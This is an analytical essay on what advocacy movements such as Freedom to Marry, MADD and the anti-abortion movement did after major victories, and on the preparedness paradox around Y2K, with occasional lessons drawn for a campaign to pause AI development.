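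Republican politicians seem to have lost more interest in abortion than anti-abortion organizations did. Two days before the 2026 midterm elections, Kristan Hawkins, the president of Students for Life, complained that Republicans were ignoring the issue. In *Don't blame the pro-life movement for Republican losses* (2026), she warned that anti-abortion voters might stay home. After the party lost heavily, Tony Perkins, another leader in the movement, suggested that the losses were a punishment for complacency. *Major right-wing group blasts GOP over 'hundreds of thousands of dead babies'* (Luthra and Panetta, 2026) reports a similar attack later that month.

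These statements show that the leaders are still active, but they are weak evidence about anyone else. Leaders can bargain with a party by threatening that voters will stay home, so they have reason to make the threat whether or not it is true. Without figures for the groups' members and donations since 2022, it is hard to say how many ordinary supporters have left. It is fairly clear that the movement lost unity and influence over its party after its greatest victory. It has not closed down as NAWSA did after 1920, probably because abortions have continued and its leaders can say, with some justification, that they have not yet won.

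### Patashnik's conditions for backlash

In *Countermobilization* (2023), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that a sustained backlash against a policy needs motives, means and opportunities. People have a motive if the policy imposes concentrated costs on them, threatens values or arrangements they are attached to, or seems to reward people they consider undeserving. They have the means if they are organized and have money and political knowledge. They have an opportunity if the political system offers places to attack the policy, and if a party or other powerful allies expect to gain by joining in.

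In the 2024 podcast episode *How backlash came to define American politics*, from Trending Globally, Patashnik applied these conditions to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health care law. The law required people to buy insurance or pay a penalty, imposed new taxes, and led insurers to cancel some existing plans, so its costs were easy to see. Doctors, hospitals and older Americans were already organized. The Republican Party united against the law and gained more than 60 House seats that year. Republicans later removed some of its least popular parts but failed to repeal it, partly because, as with abortion, trying to undo the policy caused its own backlash, this time from people who now relied on the law.

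To see whether backlash has become more common, Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic policy. There were 171 such articles in 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act, and 102 in 2017. Most of the 1960s articles concerned civil rights, but by the 2010s they covered many other areas, including health care, trade and immigration. Patashnik calls the count a rough indicator, and journalists may also have come to use the word more readily. Most of the backlashes came from conservatives, in his view because most policy changes have expanded the government's role.

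SoRelle's (2025) review of *Countermobilization* praises the theory but questions how much of what the book describes is backlash. She suggests that an industry lobbying against a rule that costs it money may be engaged in ordinary interest-group politics. She would consider reserving the term for people who fear losing status, such as the conservatives in North Carolina who opposed protections for transgender people that did them no material harm. The distinction helps explain motives, but it matters less to people defending a policy, since they can lose to a well-funded lobby as easily as to an angry public.

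### Landmark laws that met little backlash

Some major laws have met little resistance after passage. Conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare after Congress created it in 1965, although the American Medical Association had fought the proposal for years. The program paid doctors well, so its best-organized opponents had less reason to attack it. Patashnik also points out that the parties were less polarized then and many Republicans accepted a large federal role.

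His book examines three more cases of weak backlash, involving air traffic controllers, the rescue of failed savings and loan associations, and welfare benefits for people with drug convictions. The savings and loan rescue was very expensive, but all taxpayers shared the cost, and few could have noticed their share.

Policymakers can sometimes design a law to avoid backlash. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik discusses methods such as taxes that people barely notice, and argues that these improve a policy's chances without fully neutralizing its opponents. American climate policy is an example. A 2009 proposal to cap carbon emissions and make companies trade permits frightened the oil industry and people who worried about their electricity bills, and it failed in the Senate. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which mainly subsidized clean energy. In January 2024 Patashnik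 described it as having avoided a major backlash.

In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the law's subsidies without needing pressure from a mass movement. A law with few angry opponents may also have few determined defenders, and either party can undo it when it controls Congress and the presidency.

A pause in AI development would be closer to the emissions cap than to the subsidies, because it would aim to stop companies from doing something they expect to be profitable. They would have a motive and ample means to fight it from the first day. Campaigners could still influence the third condition by limiting the places where opponents can attack the policy, for example by getting the pause written into a statute that stays in force until Congress repeals it.

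## Freedom to Marry: closing an organization after it wins

Freedom to Marry, which led the national campaign for same-sex marriage, chose to close after it won. The Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* on June 26, 2015, and the organization shut on February 29, 2016. NARAL, by contrast, had stayed open after *Roe* and spent decades defending it. Freedom to Marry's leaders expected other groups to defend their win. So far they have been right about marriage, which is still legal for same-sex couples in every state, although opponents have since won a great deal on transgender issues.

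### A campaign with one goal

Evan Wolfson, a lawyer who had argued for same-sex marriage since his law school thesis in 1983, wanted an organization that worked only on that. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a California foundation, first offered him $10 million if he could match it, but other donors weren't interested (Soskis 2018, *Philanthropy’s Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*). The foundation gave him $2.5 million in 2001, and Freedom to Marry became independent in 2003.

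Freedom to Marry's income stayed between $1.2 million and $1.5 million a year until 2009. After voters in California and Maine took away same-sex couples' right to marry, the group grew from 5 people to 40 and opened an office in Washington. Its yearly revenue rose from $2.5 million in 2010 to $12.2 million in 2014. It raised nearly $60 million in all, more than three-quarters of it after 2010. Over 90 percent of the money came from individuals and private foundations. These totals probably include money it raised for its partners, because ProPublica's *Freedom To Marry Inc* shows that its charity arm took in only about $27 million from 2011 to 2015.

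Wolfson aimed to win enough states and public support that the Supreme Court would feel able to settle the matter nationwide. According to Freedom to Marry, public support grew from 27 percent in 1996 to 63 percent in 2015, and 37 states allowed same-sex couples to marry by the time the Court heard the case.

Other organizations did much of the work. Four legal groups (the American Civil Liberties Union, Lambda Legal, GLAD and the National Center for Lesbian Rights) went to court alongside private lawyers, while state groups canvassed voters and lobbied legislators. Freedom to Marry tested messages, coordinated campaigns and passed money on to its partners. The Civil Marriage Collaborative, a pool of foundations, put about $20 million into the marriage fight, increasingly in states it thought winnable, while Tim Gill, a software entrepreneur, paid for campaigns to unseat hostile state legislators.

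In 2005, Gill's foundation called the main groups to Denver, and they later agreed on a joint plan to seek marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten, weaker recognition in ten more, and a shift in public opinion in the other twenty. Soskis shows that events didn't follow the plan very closely. Outsiders whom the main groups had turned away started several of the decisive lawsuits. His review relies heavily on accounts by participants, who had reason to make the strategy look tidier than it was.

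This division of labor made it much safer to close Freedom to Marry. The country would lose its main center for persuading the public about marriage, but the legal groups that could take a defiant official to court would stay open.

### How the leaders prepared

The campaign's lobbying arm wrote in its final tax filing, which Siviq republishes, that the closure was "promised from our inception". Wolfson has said the same. Both statements came after the ruling, so they are weak evidence of how firm the promise was in 2003.

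In January 2015, the month the Court agreed to hear the case, Wolfson told employees that they would receive at least three months' pay after the decision and could use that time to look for other jobs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015) says he didn't want worry about their futures to distract them. In April, the Ford Foundation gave the campaign $350,000 through a grant titled *General support to end the exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage*. The grant ran through March 2016, nine months beyond the ruling. General support isn't tied to a particular project, so the campaign could presumably spend it on closing down.

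### The wind-down

On July 9, 2015, more than a thousand people came to a victory party where Vice President Joe Biden spoke. The staff met the next morning to plan the shutdown.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Closed the Washington office |
| By early October 2015 | Stopped raising money and turned off the "donate" button |
| December 31, 2015 | Ran the final payroll |
| January 2016 | Launched a website of history and lessons; paid out most of the lobbying arm's remaining money |
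| Early 2016 | Closed the New York office |
| February 29, 2016 | Last official day |
| September 2016 | Closed the bank accounts |

The organization had about 30 employees at the time of the ruling. Reason's *Gay Marriage Activist Group to Celebrate Victory by Shutting Down Forever* reported that Wolfson planned for most to leave by December and a few to stay until February. Other nonprofits were eager to hire them. Some went to Freedom for All Americans, a new group that campaigned for laws against discrimination and shared the New York office until Freedom to Marry closed.

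Before leaving, the staff organized their files for archives at Yale and the University of Southern California. According to Dallas Voice, they also wrote detailed analyses of their parts of the campaign for the new website. Historians at the University of California, Berkeley, recorded more than 70 hours of interviews and released them in April 2017 (Price 2017, *The Bancroft Library's Oral History Center Announces Release*).

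The lobbying arm gave away its last $1.8 million in 2016. The largest grant, $500,000, went to Georgetown University for a project on the campaign's lessons, and Wolfson went on to teach at Georgetown's law school. The rest went to six organizations for work related to marriage. The four legal groups among them, which were best placed to defend the ruling, received $720,000.

### The case for closing

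The sociologist Doug McAdam told *The Wall Street Journal* that closing after a win was far less typical than finding a new cause, as the March of Dimes did when it turned from polio to birth defects. Wolfson didn't want to run "an organization that flails around and figures out what to do next" (Metro Weekly, 2015). He also thought the promise to close helped the campaign succeed.

That is plausible. Donors who cared about marriage knew that the organization wouldn't later spend their money on something else. Other gay rights groups could cooperate more easily with a campaign that wouldn't compete with them for donors forever. But the organization's fundraising history offers little evidence for this. If Wolfson was already promising to close in 2001, the promise didn't persuade anyone to match the Haas grant, and income stayed flat for most of the decade. Donors gave far more once the campaign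 had expanded and was winning states.

Closing the organization more clearly freed people and money. Matt McTighe, who led Freedom for All Americans, said in WCLK's *After Supreme Court Decision, What's Next For Gay Rights Groups?* (2015) that the movement had an "army of really experienced, trained people" it could send into the next fight. If Freedom to Marry had stayed open, its leaders would have had to raise about as much money as before for a goal they hadn't yet chosen.

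### The case against closing

Critics worried that the organization was closing too soon. One sociologist pointed to school desegregation, which some Southern states resisted for years after the Supreme Court ordered it. Within days of *Obergefell*, some Texas clerks refused to issue marriage licenses on religious grounds. On the day of the ruling, Wolfson had told Osborne, in *Savoring the Capstone of More than Half a Life of Work*, that he expected some officials to stall but thought most would obey. Most did, and Lambda Legal soon ran a website tracking those who didn't.

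Money was a more serious concern. Donors who had given for years to win marriage might not give to a different group with a less familiar cause, and once Freedom to Marry closed, the organization they trusted could no longer ask them. Marc Solomon, the campaign's national director, warned that resources could decline. Kevin Jennings, who ran the Arcus Foundation, a major funder of gay rights, feared that the ruling would create "a false impression that this problem is solved."

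In 2015 no federal law explicitly banned discrimination against gay or transgender people at work, and most states had no such law either, so in much of the country an employer could fire someone for marrying a person of the same sex. The Supreme Court extended federal job protections to both groups in 2020, but Congress has still not passed a broad law that covers housing and public services. These gaps are a stronger argument for the whole movement to keep working than for keeping Freedom to Marry open. It had never worked on discrimination and would have been competing with groups that had.

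### The Empire State Pride Agenda and the groups that stayed

The Empire State Pride Agenda's decision to close is harder to defend. Founded in 1990, it was New York's main gay rights lobby and helped win same-sex marriage in the state in 2011. In December 2015 it announced it would close the following year because it had achieved its main policy goals. The last of these was protection for transgender people, which Governor Andrew Cuomo had promised that October through a state regulation.

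A later governor could have withdrawn the regulation, and the group had spent years trying to get the same protection into a statute. The legislature didn't pass one until January 2019, after Democrats had won control of the state senate. Other activists kept pushing for the bill in the meantime, so the closure apparently did no lasting harm. But the Pride Agenda had declared victory based on a measure that was much easier to reverse than a Supreme Court ruling. Its broad mission also made it harder to tell when the work was finished.

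Most of the larger groups stayed open and broadened their aims. The Human Rights Campaign, the largest, kept its staff and turned to discrimination laws and elections. GLAD's director talked about getting gay history into school curricula. The Arcus Foundation had begun to shift its grants away from marriage a few years before the ruling.

Data on marriage funding are much better for the years before 2015 than for the years after. Foundations gave a little over $2 million for work on marriage and civil unions in 2002 and almost $12 million in 2012, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Equal Effort*. The Haas Jr. Fund's *Freedom to Marry* grants fell from $375,000 in 2014 to $228,000 in 2015, of which $53,000 was for a documentary. Freedom to Marry's charity arm took in about $6.5 million in 2015 and $642 in 2016.

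That money may have stayed in the movement. The Movement Advancement Project's *2016 National LGBT Movement Report* found that the combined revenue of 36 large organizations rose between 2014 and 2015. But almost half of 2015 had passed before the ruling, so the increase doesn't show whether donors stayed afterwards. Transgender groups had reason to doubt that they had. Mara Keisling, who directed one of these groups, said in the fall of 2015 that greater public interest in transgender people had not brought her field more foundation money.

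### Whether the win held

The first serious threat came in June 2022, when Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Dobbs* that the Court should also reconsider *Obergefell*. Congress responded within six months by passing the Respect for Marriage Act, 61 to 36 in the Senate and 258 to 169 in the House, with votes from 12 Republican senators and 39 Republican representatives. The act requires the federal government to recognize same-sex marriages, and each state to recognize those performed in other states. It also protects religious groups that don't want to take part in weddings. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which had campaigned for California's ban in 2008, supported the bill.

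Freedom to Marry had been closed for almost seven years by then, and the Human Rights Campaign and others did the lobbying. The law doesn't require any state to let same-sex couples marry, so a state could refuse to perform new same-sex marriages if the Court overturned *Obergefell*.

Kim Davis, a former county clerk in Kentucky, asked the Court to do that in 2025. She had gone to jail for several days in 2015 for refusing to issue marriage licenses, and a jury later ordered her to pay $100,000 to a couple she had turned away. The Court declined to hear her appeal on November 10, 2025, and no justice publicly dissented. This was reassuring but not conclusive, because much of her case concerned whether she was personally liable for damages, and the justices may have thought it a poor case for reopening the question.

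Public support has stopped growing. Gallup found 60 percent in favor of same-sex marriage in May 2015, 71 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in May 2025. Republican support fell from a peak of 55 percent in 2021 and 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, when 88 percent of Democrats were in favor. In 2025 the Southern Baptist Convention called for overturning *Obergefell*, and legislators in several states proposed resolutions asking the Court to do so. The drop among Republicans is large enough to worry about, though it came later than one might have expected after the movement closed its center for persuasion in 2016.

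Opponents of same-sex marriage had meanwhile turned to transgender rights, where their chances were better, as Meyer and Staggenborg's theory of countermovements would predict. In November 2015, Houston voters repealed a local anti-discrimination law by 61 to 39 percent after a campaign about transgender women in women's bathrooms. North Carolina passed a law restricting bathroom use the following March. By 2025 more than half of the states had banned certain medical treatments for transgender minors, and that June the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban.

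Freedom to Marry probably couldn't have prevented this. It had researched how to talk about love and commitment, and that research doesn't readily answer arguments about sports or medicine. In a 2025 Pew poll, about two-thirds of Americans wanted transgender athletes to compete on teams that match their sex at birth. But those who warned in 2015 that the movement might relax too soon were right to worry about issues beyond marriage.

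### Why the win was cheap to defend

*Obergefell* was unusually easy to enforce. A couple who are refused a license know it immediately and can sue. Courts had ordered Davis to pay the couple's legal fees as well as damages, so defiance was expensive for the official but not necessarily for the movement. The ruling also needed no budget and had no expiry date, so supporters of same-sex marriage mostly didn't have to keep defending it. Supporters of the Sheppard-Towner Act had to win another vote to keep their program.

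Few people lost anything material when same-sex marriage became legal. No industry had to give up profits, and most opponents' own marriages and finances stayed the same. An AI pause would be more costly to developers and harder for outsiders to check.

The number of people with a personal stake in the ruling also grew quickly. Wolfson writes in *After gay marriage was legalized, the best thing happened* that more than a million gay Americans were married a year after the ruling. Their parents, children and employers had reason to object if a state tried to undo those marriages. Soskis cites research that found public support had grown fastest in states that legalized same-sex marriage, which suggests people became more comfortable with it once they saw it in practice.

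All of this depends on the Court upholding *Obergefell*. More than half of the states still have bans that they can't enforce now, and many could come back into force if the ruling were overturned. Voters in California, Colorado and Hawaii removed language against same-sex marriage from their constitutions in November 2024. Doing the same in more conservative states would take slow, expensive persuasion like the work Freedom to Marry used to coordinate.

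## Mothers Against Drunk Driving: continuing after the main law passed

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) won its first big national law in 1984, four years after its founding, and it is still campaigning in 2026. After each win MADD asked for another measure, because no single law could end drunk driving. Freedom to Marry, by contrast, could close because one court ruling achieved its only goal. MADD's latest win is a 2021 law that requires new cars to detect impaired drivers. Five years later, regulators have not proposed a rule to carry it out, and opponents are trying to repeal it.

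### From one death to a national drinking age

In May 1980, a drunk driver hit and killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked along a road in Fair Oaks, California. According to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) begins*, the driver had three earlier drunk-driving convictions and was out on bail after a hit-and-run arrest two days before. Cari's mother, Candace Lightner, founded MADD that September. The driver's record supported her case, since the courts had already missed several chances to keep him off the road.

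By 1982 the group had more than 100 chapters, and President Ronald Reagan had appointed Lightner to a national commission on drunk driving. According to Corrections1, 129 new laws against drunk driving had passed by 1983. On July 17, 1984, Reagan signed a law that cut federal highway grants to any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Every state had complied by 1988. The law took little effort to defend, because a state that lowered its drinking age again would lose highway money every year.

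### The next steps

MADD's later goals also included a number or a list of states. According to InfluenceWatch, a 1982 federal law offered states incentives to lower the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.15 to 0.10 percent. MADD then pressed for 0.08. In 2000 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that didn't adopt the 0.08 limit, and by 2005 every state had adopted it.

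In 2006 MADD began a campaign to require ignition interlocks, devices that a driver must blow into before the car will start, for everyone convicted of drunk driving. More than 30 states now have such a requirement. Even proposals with wide support can still face difficulty in state politics. *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through 'hostile amendments'* (Hepler and Lewis, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a California legislative committee had stripped down a major drunk-driving bill that was widely popular in the state capital.

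These goals helped organizers because progress toward them was easy to see. A chapter in a state with a limit of 0.10 knew to ask its legislators for a lower one, and could point to neighboring states that had already adopted it. The freeze campaign had no comparable goals to offer its local groups after the 1984 election.

### Goal succession and the March of Dimes

*The Volunteers* (1957), by the sociologist David Sills, is the classic study of an organization that outlived its purpose. It examines the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. Americans knew the foundation by its yearly fundraising drive, the March of Dimes. It paid for patients' care and financed Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. Within a few years polio was becoming rare in the United States, and the foundation's some 3,000 local chapters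 had almost no polio left to fight.

Sills interviewed volunteers and found that many valued the organization for more than its work on polio. He expected it to find a new purpose, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. Scholars call this goal succession, the adoption of a new goal after the first is reached or becomes irrelevant. The change was easier because the foundation's chapters and fundraising methods worked about as well for one childhood illness as for another.

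MADD is only partly an example of a movement finding a new goal after reaching its first, because it never reached its original goal. The blood alcohol limit and interlocks were new means to that same goal. But MADD also added preventing underage drinking to its mission statement in 1999, and later added fighting drugged driving. Adding a goal is less risky than replacing one, since supporters who care only about the first goal still have a reason to stay.

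### How far deaths fell, and how much the laws contributed

The federal government estimates how many people die each year in crashes in which at least one driver was at or above 0.08.

| Year | Deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes |
|---|---|
| 1982 | about 21,100 |
| 1994 | about 13,400 |
| 2005 | about 13,600 |
| 2011 | about 9,900 |
| 2021 | about 13,600 |
| 2023 | 12,429 |

Deaths per mile driven fell by roughly 70 percent from 1982 to 2023, partly because Americans drove about twice as many miles. But most of the drop in yearly deaths came before 1995, and yearly deaths have risen since 2011.

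Researchers disagree about how much of this decline the laws caused. A common estimate is that the drinking age of 21 saves around 800 lives a year, which would be about a tenth of the fall between 1982 and 1994. Thomas Dee estimated in 2001 that limits of 0.08 reduced traffic death rates by about 7 percent. Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe found in 2016 that states requiring interlocks for all convicted drivers had about 15 percent fewer deaths in alcohol-involved crashes. These estimates cover different periods and count different deaths, so their sum would not be the laws' total share.

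Other economists found much smaller effects. Christopher Ruhm's 1996 study tried to separate the effects of the laws from those of grassroots campaigns, other safety laws and economic conditions that changed at the same time. In his preferred models, most of the regulations had little or no effect on deaths, but higher beer taxes reduced them. Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum argued in 2009 that the benefit of a higher drinking age came mainly from states that had raised it before Congress pressed them to. If they are right, MADD's best-known national win saved fewer lives than its supporters believe.

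That would not necessarily mean the movement had failed. States that passed strict laws early probably also had more active campaigners, stricter police and a public that was losing patience with drunk drivers. A change in what people consider acceptable could have saved many lives without appearing in a study of any one law. Such a change is much harder to measure, though, and safer cars and an aging population account for some of the decline.

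### What kept people involved

Drunk driving keeps giving more people a strong reason to join MADD. It killed 12,429 people in 2023, most of whom left behind parents, children or friends. The sociologist Frank Weed surveyed MADD chapters in the 1980s and found that many of their officers were victims or victims' relatives, who have a reason to stay after news coverage fades. MADD can also use the yearly death count to show that the problem remains. Peace groups after the Cold War could point only to a war that had not happened, and campaigners for an AI pause would be closer to their position than to MADD's.

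MADD helped victims from the beginning. It gives its first mission statement as "to aid the victims of crimes performed by individuals driving under the influence". Its candlelight vigils spread from California to chapters around the country. In 1986 it set up institutes on victim assistance, and a 1988 federal law extended victims' rights to compensation to people hurt by drunk drivers. Volunteers always had useful work, because a chapter could accompany a family to court even in a year when the legislature had no bill to consider.

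But recurring harm alone was not enough. Doris Aiken had founded a similar group, Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID), in New York in 1978, and it stayed much smaller than MADD. In a 1996 article, John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson used a mid-1980s survey of local groups against drunk driving to ask why some attracted more people and money than others. They compared how much effort the leaders put in, which activities the group chose, and how it was organized. All three mattered, and local leaders' effort was an important part of the explanation.

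This is useful to organizers because leaders can change their own effort more easily than public opinion. However, a survey taken at one time can't fully separate cause from effect. A leader may work longer hours because volunteers and donations are already arriving and need managing.

Dorius and McCarthy (2011), in *Understanding Activist Leadership Effort in the Movement Opposing Drinking and Driving*, asked why some leaders of MADD and RID chapters worked more hours a week than others. Their model explained 45 percent of the variation. The complexity of the chapter's organization and its work supporting victims were among the factors that helped predict a leader's hours. Supporting victims may therefore sustain the leaders as well as the families, since helping a particular person is more immediately rewarding than waiting for a bill to pass. Local chapters were still fragile, and enough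 of them closed for Weed to publish a study of their failures in 1991.

MADD also faced little moral opposition. Opponents of abortion and same-sex marriage believed they were defending something good, but almost nobody defends drunk driving. Restaurants and alcohol companies fought particular measures, such as the 0.08 limit, by arguing they would punish moderate drinkers, but they couldn't easily build a mass movement around that complaint.

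### Members and money

Estimates of MADD's size in 1985 vary widely. An encyclopedia entry, *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*, lists 650,000 members in 47 states, while Arlington Magazine's *An Impaired Motorist, a Child Lost and a Mother’s Fight* lists about 2 million members and more than 400 chapters. The larger membership figure may include anyone who had sent money. Another count has only about 320 chapters. EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)* lists more than 600 chapters at a later, unspecified date.

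The reference entry *Mothers Against Drunk Driving* lists 426 employees and 8,582 volunteers in 2013, and income of $36.6 million and spending of $39.1 million in 2023. MADD took in more than $40 million a year in the mid-2000s, so its income has fallen by roughly 40 percent or more after inflation. Even with that decline, it has lasted better than most of the organizations that won a big law.

### Drift and self-preservation

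Critics of long-lived advocacy groups mainly complain that these groups drift away from what their founders wanted, or that they come to exist mostly to pay their staff and raise more money. Sheldon Messinger described an extreme case of the second problem in a 1955 article on the Townsend movement, which had campaigned for generous old-age pensions during the Depression. After Social Security and economic recovery took away much of the movement's support, its leaders concentrated on keeping the organization going, partly by holding social events and selling products such as vitamins.

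Lightner made the first complaint about MADD. She left in 1985 after disagreements with its board, when charity monitors were also questioning how much it spent on fundraising. In 2002 she told *The Washington Times* that MADD had become "far more neo-prohibitionist" than she had ever wanted, and that she had founded it to deal with drunk driving, not alcohol.

Lightner's objection has some force against the campaign on underage drinking, which covers teenagers who never drive. It is weaker against the later laws on the 0.08 limit and interlocks, which restrict only people who drive. The drinking age of 21, which Lightner championed, is broader because it stops any 20-year-old from buying a beer, even one who is walking home. MADD has also run a campaign with the brewer Anheuser-Busch, which a prohibitionist group would be unlikely to do. Lightner was not a neutral critic, since in 1994 she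 worked as a lobbyist for a restaurant trade group that opposed the 0.08 limit.

The complaint about money is harder to dismiss. In 1994 *Money* magazine reported that telemarketers had raised more than $38 million for MADD and kept nearly half of it. In 2005 the American Institute of Philanthropy, a charity watchdog, lowered MADD's grade from C to D. The institute calculated that fundraising and management took as much as 58 percent of what MADD raised. MADD reported a much lower figure because it counted part of the cost of calls and letters as public education.

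Accounting rules allow this, and it is partly reasonable for a group that wants to change behavior, since a caller asking for money can also warn people not to drive drunk. But a donor who expected to pay for victim services would probably feel misled. High fundraising costs are also predictable when a group stays open after losing the free publicity of its early years, because it has to pay to reach people who once came to it on their own.

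Unlike the Townsend leaders, MADD kept winning laws that affected people outside the organization. That record is the better test of whether MADD exists mainly to sustain itself, though it can pass that test and still spend too much on telemarketing.

### The 2021 mandate

In November 2021 a large infrastructure act became law with a provision that MADD called the most important legislation in its 41-year history. Under the provision, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, must require new passenger cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Unlike an interlock, the technology must detect impairment without the driver having to do anything. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, has estimated that this could eventually save more than 10,000 lives a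 year.

Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gave no date for a rule. The agency knew of no product on sale that could detect alcohol impairment both passively and accurately, and it was still developing ways to test one.

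Accuracy is a serious problem because sober trips far outnumber drunk ones. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. A system that judged 99.9 percent of both sober and drunk drivers correctly would stop nearly all the drunk trips, but it would also stop about 227 million sober ones, so most of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA's estimate is lower, at millions to tens of millions of errors a year. Real errors would probably cluster among people who had drunk a little, which could reduce the total. Even so, millions of stranded drivers would be a political disaster for the law.

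The mandate also affects everyone who buys a new car, whereas interlock laws burden people convicted by a court. Opponents call it a "kill switch" and government surveillance. MADD (2026) replies that the law doesn't authorize remote shutdown, tracking or access to driving data. That is accurate, but the law does require new cars to be able to prevent someone from driving them, which alone is enough to alarm many people.

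In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to block money for the mandate. CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* credited the result partly to MADD's 15-year campaign. In April, Representative Chip Roy of Texas proposed repealing the requirement. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment to deny money for the rule and let the transportation secretary study the technology instead. *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (Moran, 2026) reports that one of the amendment's three sponsors was a Democrat. The committee is much smaller than the House and Republicans control it, so its vote doesn't show that the mandate had lost its January majority in the full House.

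The June amendment had not become law by early December, as Congress had not finished the spending bill that contained it. In September, the House had approved a stopgap funding the government until December 11. A separate repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, was also pending.

NHTSA might have missed its deadline even without this opposition. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and that it had finished six by 2022, all late. Its staff then fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. MADD's earlier laws needed little from NHTSA's engineers because they withheld money from states that refused to adopt a specific numerical limit. The 2021 law depends on NHTSA, which Congress can weaken without voting on drunk driving.

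## Y2K, the ozone layer and pandemics: when prevention looks like a false alarm

People who succeed in preventing a computer failure or a pandemic have no count of victims to cite, as MADD does for drunk driving, and the public may conclude that there was never much to fear, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. In April 2020 the virologist Christian Drosten complained that Germans saw hospitals coping and couldn't understand why the shops had to close.

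### What a quiet outcome can show

When nothing bad happens, there are two possible explanations. Either the danger was real and prevention worked, or there was no danger. Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is wrong, nothing will happen whatever anyone does. If it is right, there will be a disaster unless prevention works, which has a probability of *r*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the chance that the danger was real after a quiet outcome:

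P(danger | quiet) = 0.5*r* / (0.5*r* + 0.5) = *r* / (1 + *r*)

| Chance that prevention works against a real danger (*r*) | Belief that the danger was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 49% |

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, someone who thinks prevention is very reliable should hardly change her mind about the danger, while someone who thinks prevention is useless should decide that the warning was wrong. The two can reasonably disagree even if they started with the same view of the danger. People fall for the preparedness paradox when they reason as if prevention were useless, although somebody had taken effective precautions.

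The formula doesn't help campaigners much either. Its result never rises above 50 percent, so a quiet outcome can't make the danger more likely than it seemed at the start. An organizer who cites the absence of a disaster as proof that a law worked makes the opposite mistake.

Both sides need other evidence, such as what happened where people took no precautions. Suppose a second country did nothing and, if the danger was real, had only a 20 percent chance of escaping harm. If it escapes too, someone who thought there was a 49 percent chance that the danger was real should lower that to 16 percent. Critics of the Y2K repairs relied on this kind of comparison.

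### Y2K

In the 1950s and 1960s, programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. They expected companies and governments to replace the machines and software before this caused trouble, according to the Senate Y2K committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many of the programs were still running in the 1990s. In 2000, a computer that read "00" as 1900 might calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old.

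According to Slate, the people who raised the alarm about Y2K emphasized the worst case. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, wrote that "we're accelerating toward disaster". In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warned President Clinton that the tax and Social Security agencies might stop functioning. The world eventually spent about $300 billion on the problem, according to an estimate in *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, published in The Conversation.

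Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Some failures probably never made the news. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee on Y2K, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. He closed the committee on the day it released its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), subtitled "Crisis Averted".

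Skeptics thought there had been no crisis to avert. They pointed to Italy, the former Soviet bloc and poorer countries, which had spent comparatively little, according to *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand column from that January. The economist John Quiggin made the main academic case in *The Y2K scare* (2005), which argues that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. For most systems, he would have preferred "fix on failure", repairing a program when it breaks. Australia's Treasury had been calm at the time and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

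Quiggin's best evidence comes from before the deadline. Many computers were already handling dates in 2000 or later, and the research firm Gartner suggested that about 30 percent of failures would occur before 2000. But in his retrospective *Y2K*, Quiggin writes that 1999 passed without serious incidents, even for schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little or nothing to prepare. Anyone who expected a catastrophe should have become less worried during that year.

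Defenders of the repairs reply that those who did not prepare benefited from other people's work, because software companies sent corrected versions to customers all over the world. This would raise an unprepared country's chance of escaping a real danger. If that chance rose from 20 percent to 80 in the numerical example, the country's escape would lower the belief that the danger was real only from 49 percent to 43.

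This reply works well for standard software but less well for programs that organizations had written for themselves. Those programs, however, were mostly in large organizations, which took the problem seriously. Bowen (2015), who worked as a programmer at the time, recalls that big companies often had the oldest and most trouble-prone systems and worked hardest on them, while some small organizations largely ignored the problem. The small firms that did nothing and avoided trouble are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to a large bank that did the same.

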